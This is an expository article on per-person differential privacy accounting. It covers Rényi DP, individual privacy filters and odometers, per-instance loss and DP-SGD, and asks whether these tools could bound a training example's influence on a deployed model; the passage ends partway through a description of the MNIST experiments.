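# Using per-person privacy accounting to bound how much each training example influences a deployed model

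## What does it mean for one example to influence a model's outputs?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can change the results of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and organizations including Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have since used it to release information about groups of people without exposing the individuals in them. Per-person privacy accounting refines DP by keeping a separate running total of each record's influence, instead of assuming that every record influences each analysis as much as any record could. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, proved that a system can keep every record's total under a fixed limit even when an analyst chooses each analysis after seeing the earlier results.

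A language model's training set is also a dataset, and the model's answers are results of a computation on it. The same running totals might therefore bound how much one document, or one person's writing, contributes to a deployed model's answers over many queries. Nobody seems to have published a complete scheme for this. The parts come from separate work on training, on retrieval and on adding noise to a model's answers, and some of the connections between them are inferences. Any such bound depends on how we define "influence".

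### Why compare distributions?

The natural test is to train a model with the example, train another without it, and compare. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this classical notion of influence as

$$m(\theta(S)) - m(\theta(S^{-i})),$$

where $S$ is the training set, $S^{-i}$ is the same set without example $i$, $\theta(\cdot)$ is the model that training produces, and $m$ is any measurement on that model, such as its error on a test question.

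Training starts from random weights and visits the examples in a random order, so the same dataset gives a different model each time. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images of the same class. Existing methods gave one of those images a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. A language model usually adds more randomness because it samples its words. We therefore can't separate the example's effect from chance by comparing one pair of outputs.

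An example's influence can be defined as the difference between two probability distributions of outputs, one for training with the example and one for training without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave open how to measure this difference, and the most influential example can depend on the measure. In one of their toy regression problems, removing one example moved the average prediction most, but removing another changed the distribution most. Removing the second example shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. Panda and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which removing one data point raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, and removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who retrains once should care more about the first point, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model should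 care more about the second.

A simple and widely used measure is the memorisation score, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined for models that assign labels:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{model trained on } S \text{ predicts } y_i] - \Pr[\text{model trained on } S^{-i} \text{ predicts } y_i].$$

Here $y_i$ is the label the dataset gives example $i$. Feldman treats the label as memorised when the score exceeds some constant such as 0.5. The score measures an example's influence on itself. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends the idea to pairs, measuring how much a model's performance on one text depends on whether another text was in the training set.

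Distributions describe the training procedure, but the deployed model is a single draw from it. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this point about data attribution, the family of methods that estimate the effect of given training examples. Most of these methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not what an example did to a particular model. DP has the same limitation because its probabilities are also taken over the randomness of the training procedure.

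### The guarantee

Exact statistics can reveal information about individuals, even when each statistic looks harmless alone. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of 500,000 dollars, hires a man called Rick, and then announces an average of 505,000 dollars. Anyone can work out that Rick earns 630,000 dollars (26 × 505,000 minus 25 × 500,000). Adding random noise to the published averages would make it unclear whether the change came from Rick or from the noise, and DP gives a precise definition of this uncertainty.

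The definition starts from *neighbouring datasets*, which differ in one record. Usually, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Some definitions instead replace one record with another, which keeps the size fixed. A replacement is a larger change because it combines a removal and an addition, so numerical bounds for one definition can't be used unchanged for the other. Here, neighbours differ by the presence or absence of one record. The *protected unit*, meaning what counts as one record, is chosen separately and may be a text sequence, a document or all of one person's data.

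A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every dataset $S$, every record $i$ in it and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(S^{-i}) \in E] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with $S$ and $S^{-i}$ swapped. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000.

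The set $E$ can be any set of outputs, such as answers that name a certain person or recommend a certain product, so the definition is relevant to influence as well as secrecy. DP also limits how well anyone can guess from the output whether the record was included. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a guesser whose false positive and false negative rates are equal must be wrong at least 27% of the time, by a formula restated in Zhang's *From One Query to Many* (2026). Panda and colleagues define influence in nearly the same terms, as how easily a statistical test can distinguish a model trained with the example from one trained without it.

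For a single output $o$, the *privacy loss* is the logarithm of how much likelier that output is with the record than without it:

$$L(o) = \log \frac{\Pr[A(S) = o]}{\Pr[A(S^{-i}) = o]}$$

(with densities in place of probabilities when outputs are continuous). If $\delta = 0$, DP keeps this number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every output. A positive $\delta$ permits exceptions, whether mild or severe. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the same $\delta$ covers both an algorithm whose protection weakens gradually in rare cases and one that, with probability $\delta$, reveals outright whether the record was present.

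Mironov's alternative keeps more information about the whole spread of the privacy loss. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ that comes with an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{\log \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\left[e^{(\alpha - 1) L(o)}\right]}{\alpha - 1}.$$

Here $P$ is the output distribution with the record and $Q$ is the one without it, $L(o) = \log(P(o)/Q(o))$ is the privacy loss defined earlier, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over outputs $o$ drawn from $P$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average privacy loss. As $\alpha$ grows, outputs with large losses get more weight, and at $\alpha = \infty$ the divergence is the largest loss over all outputs. An algorithm satisfies $(\alpha, \rho)$-Rényi differential privacy (RDP) if, for any two neighbouring datasets, the divergence between its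 output distributions is at most $\rho$ in both directions.

An RDP guarantee converts into an ordinary one. If an algorithm is $(\alpha, \rho)$-RDP, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 it is also

$$\left(\rho + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1},\ \delta\right)\text{-DP}.$$

In Mironov's proof, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an event with and without the record. A bound of $\rho$ on the divergence implies $p \le (e^{\rho} q)^{1 - 1/\alpha}$. If $e^{\rho} q$ is at most $\delta^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$, then $p$ is at most $\delta$, and the allowance covers it. If $e^{\rho} q$ is larger, then $p$ is at most $e^{\rho} q$ times $\delta^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$, and the logarithm of that extra factor is the second term of the new $\varepsilon$. In practice, one computes $\rho$ at many orders and keeps the smallest resulting $\varepsilon$. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*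 (2024) notes that tighter conversions exist, but their formulas are more complicated.

### A worked example: the noisy sum

Suppose each record contributes a number, and an algorithm publishes the total plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Removing a record that contributes $q$ moves the centre of the bell curve by $q$ and changes nothing else. If the published figure lands a distance $z$ above the true total, the privacy loss works out at

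$$\frac{2qz + q^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Noise can push $z$ as high as it likes, so the loss has no ceiling, and no finite $\varepsilon$ works with $\delta = 0$. The Rényi divergence is nevertheless finite at every finite order, and very simple:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha q^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a record with $q = 1$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the order $\alpha = 2$ gives $\rho = 0.01$, but the conversion adds 13.8, which makes the resulting $\varepsilon$ too large to be useful. The best order is about 54, where $\rho$ is 0.27 and the conversion adds 0.26, giving $\varepsilon = 0.53$.

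A record's privacy loss is proportional to the square of its contribution, so a record that contributes 0.1 has a hundredth of the privacy loss of one that contributes 1. For the smaller contribution, the same conversion gives a figure of about 0.05. Conventional accounting would assign both records the privacy loss of the largest contribution that the rules allow. DP-SGD, the standard method for training models with DP, also builds on noisy sums. It clips each example's gradient (the direction and size of the change that the example would make to the model) and adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

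### Adding up, and not adding up

Privacy loss accumulates over repeated analyses, and RDP makes it easy to track. If one analysis is $(\alpha, \rho_1)$-RDP and another is $(\alpha, \rho_2)$-RDP, publishing both results is $(\alpha, \rho_1 + \rho_2)$-RDP. This property is called *composition*. It holds even if the analyst designs the second analysis after reading the first result, provided that $\rho_2$ covers the second analysis whatever the first result was. Mironov's proof writes the joint probability of the two results as the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The second analysis contributes a factor of at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\rho_2}$ for every possible first result, so that factor comes out of the integral and the two bounds add.

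If a record contributes 1 to each of a hundred noisy sums, its privacy loss in RDP is therefore a hundred times its loss from one sum. This converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.8. Adding up a hundred $\varepsilon$ values of 0.53 would give 53, which is why people add the losses in RDP and convert once at the end. A record that contributes only 0.1 to each of the hundred sums has a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.53, the same as a record that contributes 1 to a single sum.

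Ordinary composition requires the privacy losses $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ to be fixed in advance. This is easy for worst-case losses, but an individual record's loss depends on the question, which may depend on earlier answers, so it can't be known beforehand. Feldman and Zrnic's theorem covers this harder setting, which they call fully adaptive composition.

Some computations add nothing to the total privacy loss. Once an algorithm has produced a private output, anyone can summarise it, combine it with public information or feed it to another program without weakening the guarantee. This property is called *post-processing*. It doesn't cover computations that read the raw data again, as Zhang notes.

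### From confidentiality to influence

Privacy researchers built these totals to keep records confidential, and the definition of DP partly answers whether they can also limit influence. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) proves that if training satisfies DP with $\delta = 0$, no example's memorisation score exceeds $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. This is because the probability of a prediction without the example must be at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its probability with the example, and the latter is at most 1. The same limit applies to the change in probability of any answer, because the proof doesn't depend on the prediction being about the example itself.

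The ceiling is only useful when $\varepsilon$ is small. It is 0.095 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.63 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but at $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 0.993, which rules out almost nothing. The ceiling keeps every score under Feldman's illustrative threshold of 0.5 only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.69.

Even a small total may be the wrong tool, depending on what someone wants from it. Three aims are easy to run together here.

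DP is meant to limit what an observer can learn about a record, but it does not prevent every harmful inference about a person. Fioretto and colleagues describe a smoker whose insurer raises his premium after he takes part in a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. DP does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both join a survey about a genetic disease. A change in Ada's genes could change both their records, and so affect the result by up to twice what $\varepsilon$ allows for one record. The effect of changing only Ada's record stays within $\varepsilon$, however closely the two are related. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that DP limits the causal effect of a data point but not what people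 can infer from correlations.

That causal reading makes DP useful for another aim, limiting an example's effect on behaviour, though the fit is loose. Panda and colleagues note that DP covers the worst pair of neighbouring datasets and yields a number with no sign, while questions about influence concern the dataset actually used and whether the example pushed an answer up or down. DP gives only an upper bound on an example's effect, so it can certify that the effect was small but not that it was large. A record's content can also remain in the model even when the record itself had little effect. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that in a small language model, near-duplicates greatly reduce a text's influence on itself, while the text remains almost extractable.

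DP conflicts with naming the sources of an answer. Consider a system that answers from a collection of documents and displays the ones it used. If a document is not in the collection, the chance of displaying it is zero. Zhang observes that DP then requires the chance to be at most $\delta$ when the document *is* in the collection, so a system that reliably shows its sources cannot satisfy any meaningful guarantee for them. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (2024) proposes a relaxed condition, counterfactual credit attribution, for algorithms that return an answer along with a list of credited inputs. For any input that is not always on the list, the distribution of results given that the input is not credited must be $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-close to the distribution when the algorithm runs without that input. An algorithm that never credits anything meets the condition only if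 it is differentially private.

The relaxation does not compose, so it cannot support a running total. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, show this with a toy model that writes two letters and can draw on one document. Without the document, it writes "ab" with some small probability $p$ and "ba" otherwise. With the document, it picks its first letter with the same odds. After "b", it always writes "a" and credits the document. After "a", it either writes "a" and credits the document or writes "b" and credits nothing, with equal chances. Each step satisfies the condition perfectly, but the only uncredited text the model can produce with the document is "ab", which has probability $p$ without it. Shrinking $p$ makes this mismatch arbitrarily large. Cohen and Zhang study only documents that a model consults when it answers, and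 leave open how to credit training data for individual answers.

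## How is each person's privacy loss tracked when every analysis depends on the last?

Ordinary composition requires every privacy loss to be known in advance, which is a problem when a person's loss depends on earlier answers. For example, a hospital might answer an analyst's questions with noisy counts of its patients. If the first answer suggests that asthma is common, the analyst next asks how many patients use an inhaler. Otherwise, she asks how many have diabetes. A patient with an inhaler and no diabetes adds 1 to the inhaler count and 0 to the diabetes count, so his privacy loss at the second step depends on the first answer. Because that answer contains random noise, his loss is random too.

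The hospital could record the largest privacy loss that any question the analyst might have asked would cause him. That makes the recorded loss fixed again, but Feldman and Zrnic say it probably cancels the benefit of individual accounting, because a person's loss varies so much from question to question. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) uses the term "partial adaptivity" for ordinary composition, where the analyst can adapt the questions to earlier answers but the limit on each question's privacy loss is fixed in advance. In full adaptivity, those limits can depend on the answers too.

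*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) began the study of full adaptivity. One of its examples is a program that asks noisy questions until an answer passes a threshold. Nobody can state a useful $\varepsilon$ for this program beforehand, because it might run for any length of time. Rogers and colleagues proved that if it stops after 40 questions, one can add up the 40 $\varepsilon$ values as though that number had been planned. The same approach fails for advanced composition, a tighter rule under which the total for $k$ equal questions grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. The tighter rule relies on positive and negative privacy losses partly cancelling out, and an analyst who decides when to stop can choose a moment when the losses haven't cancelled out.

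Rogers and colleagues therefore defined two tools. A *privacy filter* takes a fixed budget and halts the analyses before the loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far, which must hold wherever the analyst stops. They proved that an odometer must sometimes give looser bounds than a filter. Their odometer is looser than advanced composition by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\log \log n}$ for $n$ records. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.7 for a billion records.

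### Individual and per-instance loss

These tools keep one total for everybody. Ebadi, Sands and Schneider (2015), in *Differential Privacy: Now it's Getting Personal*, had already given each record its own budget. They imagine an analyst who studies people with AB-negative blood (0.6% of the population) on Monday and smokers on Tuesday. With a single shared budget, Monday's study reduces the budget left for everyone, even though it didn't use most of the records. Their system, ProPer, deducts only from the budgets of records that a query uses, and silently leaves a record out of any query that would exceed that record's budget.

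Feldman and Zrnic describe ProPer's composition as non-adaptive, though its formal model does let the analyst's program act on earlier answers. A bigger difference is the price. In ProPer, a record that takes part in a query pays the full $\varepsilon$, however little it changes the answer. Feldman and Zrnic charge a record according to how much it could change the answer. Write $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ for the outputs so far and $A_t$ for the next analysis. The *individual privacy loss* of record $X_i$ at step $t$ is

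$$\rho_t^{(i)} = \sup_{S \ni X_i} D_\alpha^{\leftrightarrow}\big(A_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, S) \,\|\, A_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, S^{-i})\big).$$

The supremum is over all datasets $S$ that contain the record, up to some maximum size, and the double arrow means the larger of the two directions of the divergence. For a sum with Gaussian noise, the other records cancel out, which leaves $\alpha q^2 / 2\sigma^2$.

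Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, fixed the dataset too. *Per-instance privacy loss* is the divergence that a record causes in the actual dataset, with no supremum over possible datasets. It can be much smaller than the worst case. Wang describes an algorithm with $\varepsilon = 10$ for the worst pair of datasets that might have a loss of only 0.1 on a particular dataset. The individual and per-instance losses are equal for noisy sums but can differ greatly for other computations. In linear regression, Wang notes, there may be no limit to how much a given person could change the result across possible datasets, even though their effect in the real dataset is finite.

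Privacy is guaranteed only when the privacy loss of every record that could be in the dataset stays under the same limit. One person's loss isn't a guarantee on its own, because it depends on that person's sensitive data.

### The theorem

Fix an order $\alpha$ and a budget $B$, and let the cost $\rho_t$ of each step depend on the earlier outputs in any way at all. Feldman and Zrnic's theorem says that if

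$$\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots + \rho_k \le B$$

almost surely, then the whole sequence is $(\alpha, B)$-RDP. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, so the budget must hold for every sequence of outputs that can really occur.

For example, suppose the first analysis has a privacy loss of 0.2. If its result is high, the second analysis has a loss of 0.8 and the third has none. If its result is low, the losses are 0.1 and 0.7. Ordinary composition adds the largest possible loss at each step, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.7. The theorem instead uses the largest total along any path. Both paths total 1, so the bound is 1. If one path totaled 0.5 and the other 1.5, the bound would be 1.5, however unlikely the second path was.

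The proof is short. Let $L_t$ be the privacy loss of the $t$-th output, given the earlier ones. Probabilities of successive outputs multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total privacy loss is $L = L_1 + \dots + L_k$. By the definition of Rényi divergence, if we know the earlier outputs and average over the next one,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)L_t} \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\right] \le e^{(\alpha-1)\rho_t}.$$

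Now define a quantity that starts at $M_0 = 1$ and compares the losses so far with the costs so far:

$$M_t = \exp\big((\alpha-1)\left[(L_1 - \rho_1) + \dots + (L_t - \rho_t)\right]\big).$$

At each step, $M$ is multiplied by a random factor $e^{(\alpha-1)L_t}$ and divided by $e^{(\alpha-1)\rho_t}$, which is at least as large as the average of that factor. Its expected next value is therefore never higher than its current value:

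$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}] = M_{t-1}\, e^{-(\alpha-1)\rho_t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)L_t} \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\right] \le M_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a sequence a *supermartingale*. A gambler's money is an example when the game is fair or favors the house. The argument works even when $\rho_t$ depends on earlier outputs, because the first $t-1$ outputs determine it and we can treat it as a constant when averaging over the $t$-th output.

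Applying the inequality step by step gives $\mathbb{E}[M_k] \le 1$. The costs never add up to more than $B$, so $M_k$ is at least $e^{(\alpha-1)(L-B)}$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)L}\right] \le e^{(\alpha-1)B}.$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\alpha - 1$ turns the left side into the Rényi divergence of the whole sequence, which is at most $B$. The same argument with the two datasets swapped covers the other direction. (Feldman and Zrnic average over outputs without the record and use the power $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha - 1$, which comes to the same thing.)

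A filter may stop at a random time $T$, so its proof also needs the optional stopping theorem. By this theorem, no stopping strategy can turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, provided that the gambler decides when to stop using only past rounds and the number of rounds is bounded. It follows that $\mathbb{E}[M_T] \le 1$.

Lécuyer (2021), in *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy*, gives a second proof that works backwards. The privacy loss from the last analysis can't exceed what remains of the budget $B$, so he replaces that loss with $B$ minus all the earlier losses. The loss from the second-to-last analysis then cancels against the same term in that remainder, and so on back to the first, until only $B$ is left.

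The theorem also gives a better filter for ordinary DP. With a total budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, adding the $\varepsilon$ values allows 100 questions that each use $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The filter of Rogers and colleagues, as Feldman and Zrnic restate it, allows about 150, and Feldman and Zrnic's own filter allows 349.

### Choosing the order

Ordinary RDP accounting can pick the best order $\alpha$ at the end, but when the RDP bounds depend on the outputs, the best order can depend on them too. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) states that one must in general fix $\alpha$ before running an RDP filter. The paper's own filter tracks the loss from the outputs actually released.

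Lécuyer proposes a filter that tracks several orders and stops only when all of them have run out of budget. His proof applies the theorem to an order that still has budget. This looks like a gap, because the theorem requires a single order that stays within budget on every sequence of outputs, and different sequences can leave different orders with budget. Stopping as soon as any order runs out is safe but leaves some of the budget unused.

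Gaussian noise avoids the problem because a person's privacy loss from each analysis is then $\alpha$ times a number that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Limiting the sum of those numbers limits the total loss at every order $\alpha$, so an analyst can choose the best order at the end.

### The individual filter

Feldman and Zrnic apply the theorem to each record separately. Before each analysis, their filter does the following:

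1. For each record, compute the individual loss $\rho_t^{(i)}$ that the analysis would cause, using the record's own value and the earlier outputs. An upper bound will also do.
2. Include the record if its past charges plus this one come to at most $B$. Otherwise, leave it out.
3. Charge the included records, and charge the others nothing.
4. Run the analysis on the included records and publish the result.

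The filter drops records, but the analyst can keep running analyses for as long as they like. A dropped record can return later, because skipping an analysis uses none of its privacy budget. If a record has 0.01 of its budget left, the filter excludes it from an analysis that would use 0.02 but can include it in a later one that uses 0.005. Feldman and Zrnic prove that everything published this way satisfies ordinary $(\alpha, B)$-RDP, with the same limit for everyone.

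The decision about a record depends only on its own value and on published results, so nobody has to hold all the data in one place. Each person's phone could run its own filter and stop responding when the budget runs out.

Consider a platform that records one number between 0 and 1 for each user every day, and publishes the daily total with Gaussian noise. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2 = 50$ (a standard deviation of about 7), and set $\alpha = 2$ and $B = 1$. A user who contributes $q$ then pays

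$$\frac{2q^2}{2 \times 50} = \frac{q^2}{50}.$$

The largest possible charge is 0.02. Standard accounting charges this to everyone every day, so the platform would have to stop after 50 days. With individual accounting, it depends on the user:

| User's contribution | Average charge per day | Days until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every day | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.5 every day | 0.005 | 200 |
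| 1 on one day in twenty | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 every day | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

The last user contributes 500 in total before running out of budget, while the first contributes only 50. Because budget use grows with the square of each contribution, many small contributions use less of it than a few large ones with the same total. This kind of budget limits how well anyone can detect a person's presence in the results, but it doesn't put a single cap on the sum of what the person contributes.

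The filter also distorts the answers. Suppose the platform has 10,000 users, of whom 300 contribute 1 every day and the rest contribute 1 on one day in twenty. The daily total is about 785 for the first 50 days. On day 51, the 300 daily users have no budget left, and the total falls to about 485, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Feldman and Zrnic guarantee accuracy only for the records that remain in the analysis, so the published answers are useful only while nearly everyone is still within budget. The privacy guarantee holds even after people run out of budget. A filter applied to documents would have the same accuracy problem, because it would drop the most heavily used ones first.

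The budget in this example is also too large to put a tight bound on influence. At order 2 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it converts to $\varepsilon = 14.8$. Because the noise is Gaussian, the platform can switch to an order of about 6, which gives $\varepsilon = 5.8$. To reach $\varepsilon = 0.5$ with the same numbers of days, it would have to raise the standard deviation of the noise from 7 to about 75.

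The same arithmetic works for DP-SGD, where a clipped gradient replaces the daily number. Feldman and Zrnic used the filter to train a model on handwritten digits.

### Why a dropped record stops leaking

We can see why the filter is private by comparing two runs, one on a dataset with Ann's record and one on the same dataset without it. If both runs have produced the same outputs so far, every other person's privacy losses are the same in both, because they depend only on that person's own value and those outputs. The filter therefore includes the same other people in both runs.

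If the filter leaves Ann out of the next analysis, both runs analyse the same records, so the next output has the same distribution in both and reveals nothing more about her. If the filter includes her, the two runs differ only in her record. Her charge covers this difference, whoever else is still in the analysis, because it is set for the worst dataset she could be in. Her charges never add up to more than $B$, so the theorem applies.

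Per-instance losses are never larger and often much smaller, but the argument does not work with them because a person's per-instance loss depends on who else is in the dataset.

Suppose an analyst asks for the highest income in a group, and the system publishes it with Gaussian noise. Ann earns 10, Bob earns 9, and the next person earns 4. To keep the numbers simple, let each person's per-instance charge be the square of how far the true maximum moves when that person is removed, and give everyone a budget of 25. If Ann is in the dataset, removing her lowers the maximum from 10 to 9, so her charge is 1. Removing Bob instead leaves the maximum at 10, so his charge is 0. If Ann was never in the dataset, removing Bob lowers the maximum from 9 to 4, so his charge is 25, which is his whole budget.

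Other questions that don't involve Bob then use up the rest of Ann's budget. After the filter has dropped her, the analyst asks how many people in the group are beekeepers, and Bob is the only one. If Ann was in the original dataset, Bob still has budget and the noisy answer centres on 1. If she wasn't, the filter has already dropped Bob and the answer centres on 0. The answer therefore gives information about whether Ann was in the dataset, but the accounting records no privacy loss for her. The analyst can repeat the question 25 times before Bob's budget runs out, and average the answers to remove much of the noise.

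With the supremum over datasets, Bob's charge for the income question is the same whether or not Ann is there. It is 81, because in some datasets nobody else earns anything. This is more than his whole budget, so the filter excludes him from the question. It also excludes Ann and anyone else who earns more than 5, which makes the answer useless. Individual accounting works well for sums, where a record's effect doesn't depend on the other records. It can be very wasteful for a maximum, or for any other computation where one record can matter much more in some datasets than in others.

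### Tracking the loss without dropping anyone

The theorem still holds for per-instance losses. The problem in Ann's case came from using those losses to decide who takes part. A system that only keeps totals and never drops anyone can safely add up either kind of loss.

Feldman and Zrnic build such a tracker for each record from a series of filters, each with a small budget $\Delta$ that no single charge may exceed. The tracker starts at $\Delta$. When the next charge would take the current filter over budget, the system opens a new filter for that record and adds another $\Delta$ to the tracker. Each filter limits the loss over its stretch of analyses to $\Delta$, so by ordinary composition the loss over the first $m$ stretches is at most $m\Delta$.

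The tracker uses small filters instead of reporting the sum of a person's privacy losses because the theorem's bound is in terms of a fixed budget, and the sum so far is random. The filters supply fixed budgets but introduce some rounding. With $\Delta = 0.1$, five losses of 0.02 fill a filter exactly, so no budget is wasted. But only one loss of 0.06 fits, because two would total 0.12, so the tracker rises by 0.1 for every 0.06 of actual loss. A larger $\Delta$ wastes less budget in this way but makes the reading coarser. With $\Delta = 1$, the user whose privacy loss is 0.0002 a day would have a reading of 1 from the first day.

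Lécuyer notes that the guarantee holds only for a number of filters $m$ fixed in advance, so the tracker isn't an odometer in the sense of Rogers and colleagues. An analyst who watches the reading and stops whenever she likes can't treat the reading at that moment as a bound, because Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer's bound must be looser.

Lécuyer's odometer lets an analyst stop early and report a smaller privacy loss than planned, with only a small increase in the bound. It uses a sequence of filters that double in size, and converts to ordinary DP with $\log(2f^2/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$, where $f$ is the number of the current filter. At $\alpha = 10$ and the fifth filter, this adds about 0.43 to $\varepsilon$. Tracking several orders at once adds a little more. In one experiment, Lécuyer fine-tuned an image model with a plan of 50 passes through the data, which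 would give $\varepsilon = 5.76$. With the odometer, he could stop after 20 passes and report 4.7. With a filter, he would have had to report the full 5.76 wherever he stopped.

For a deployed model, a filter is enough to enforce a fixed cap on each document's privacy loss. Reporting how much loss a document has accumulated so far, at a time that depends on the answers, requires an odometer. Lécuyer's odometer keeps one total for everybody. One could probably run a copy for each record, since his proof compares only two neighbouring datasets at each step, but neither paper proves this.

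### Keeping the totals secret

A person's total privacy loss is itself sensitive. On the platform above, each day adds $q^2/50$ to a user's total, so anyone who sees the increase can work out the user's number. If a question counts the people with some disease, a person's total rises only if they have it. Ebadi and colleagues call the budgets in ProPer "highly sensitive" for the same reason, and ProPer doesn't tell the analyst which records it has dropped. Even the number of dropped records depends on the data, so a system that published it would have to add noise and count the privacy loss, as with any other answer.

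People can see their own totals, however. Feldman and Zrnic note that each total depends only on that person's data and on results that are already public, so showing it to that person reveals nothing more about anyone else.

Per-instance totals are harder to share, because they depend on the whole dataset. Wang advises the data holder to keep them confidential, even from the people who contributed the data. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, show what can go wrong. They use a version of per-instance loss that also depends on the output that was actually published. Suppose a system publishes a count $Q$ with Gaussian noise, and the result is $o$. An attacker knows that she isn't in the dataset, and that adding her would raise the count by 1. The system tells her the size of her privacy loss, which is

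$$\ell = \frac{|2o - 2Q - 1|}{2\sigma^2}.$$

She knows everything in this equation except $Q$. Solving for $Q$ gives two candidates, $Q = o - \tfrac{1}{2} \pm \sigma^2 \ell$, and with probability 1 only one of them is a whole number, so she learns the exact count and the noise protects nobody. For example, if the true count is 0 and the published figure is 0.1, the candidates are 0 and −0.8.

Redberg and Wang publish a noisy function instead of the privacy losses. Anyone can enter their own data and get an upper bound on their privacy loss that holds with high probability, and the function reveals little about anyone else. Their formulas cover models such as logistic regression but require a convex loss function, which rules out neural networks.

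## How much do the losses of different training examples vary?

Individual accounting helps only if most records lose much less privacy than the worst case. In DP-SGD, the worst case is an example whose gradient reaches the clipping limit at every step. Many examples have much smaller gradients, especially once the model fits them well.

### How DP-SGD works

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes DP-SGD as the state-of-the-art method for private training, and names Google and Meta among the companies that have used it. Training starts from random weights and repeats five steps:

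1. Pick a random batch. Each example enters it with the same small probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, and leave the rest alone.
4. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights a small distance in the resulting direction.

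Some versions divide by the actual batch size instead. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that this requires far more noise, because one example can dominate the average if the batch happens to contain only one or two.

If every example took part in every step, each step would be a noisy sum like the ones above. An example whose clipped gradient has length $g$ would have a privacy loss in that step of $\alpha g^2 / (2\sigma^2 C^2)$. Standard accounting sets $g = C$ for every example.

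Random batches make the loss much smaller, because someone who sees the result of a step doesn't know whether the example was in the batch. Without the example, the result follows a bell curve. With it, the result follows the same curve with probability $1-p$ and a curve shifted by $g$ with probability $p$. At order 2, the divergence of the second distribution from the first works out at

$$\log\left(1 + p^2\left(e^{g^2/(\sigma C)^2} - 1\right)\right).$$

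With $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, an example whose gradient is at the clipping limit has a privacy loss of 0.00017 per step, compared with 1 if it were used in every step. An example with a gradient a tenth as long has a loss of about 0.000001 per step. After 10,000 steps, the total losses are 1.7 and 0.01.

This privacy loss is added to an example's total at every step, even when the example isn't in the batch, because the formula already accounts for the chance that it was left out. Individual accounting therefore needs the gradient length of every example at every step, while ordinary training computes gradients only for the batch. Feldman and Zrnic note that this removes the computational advantage of small batches.

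### The first test

Feldman and Zrnic tested their filter on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses every image at every step, rather than DP-SGD with random batches. They first trained for as long as worst-case accounting allowed. Images with short gradients still had budget left at that point, and the filter let training continue on them for up to 35 more steps. If an image's remaining budget couldn't cover its gradient, the algorithm shortened the gradient until it could.

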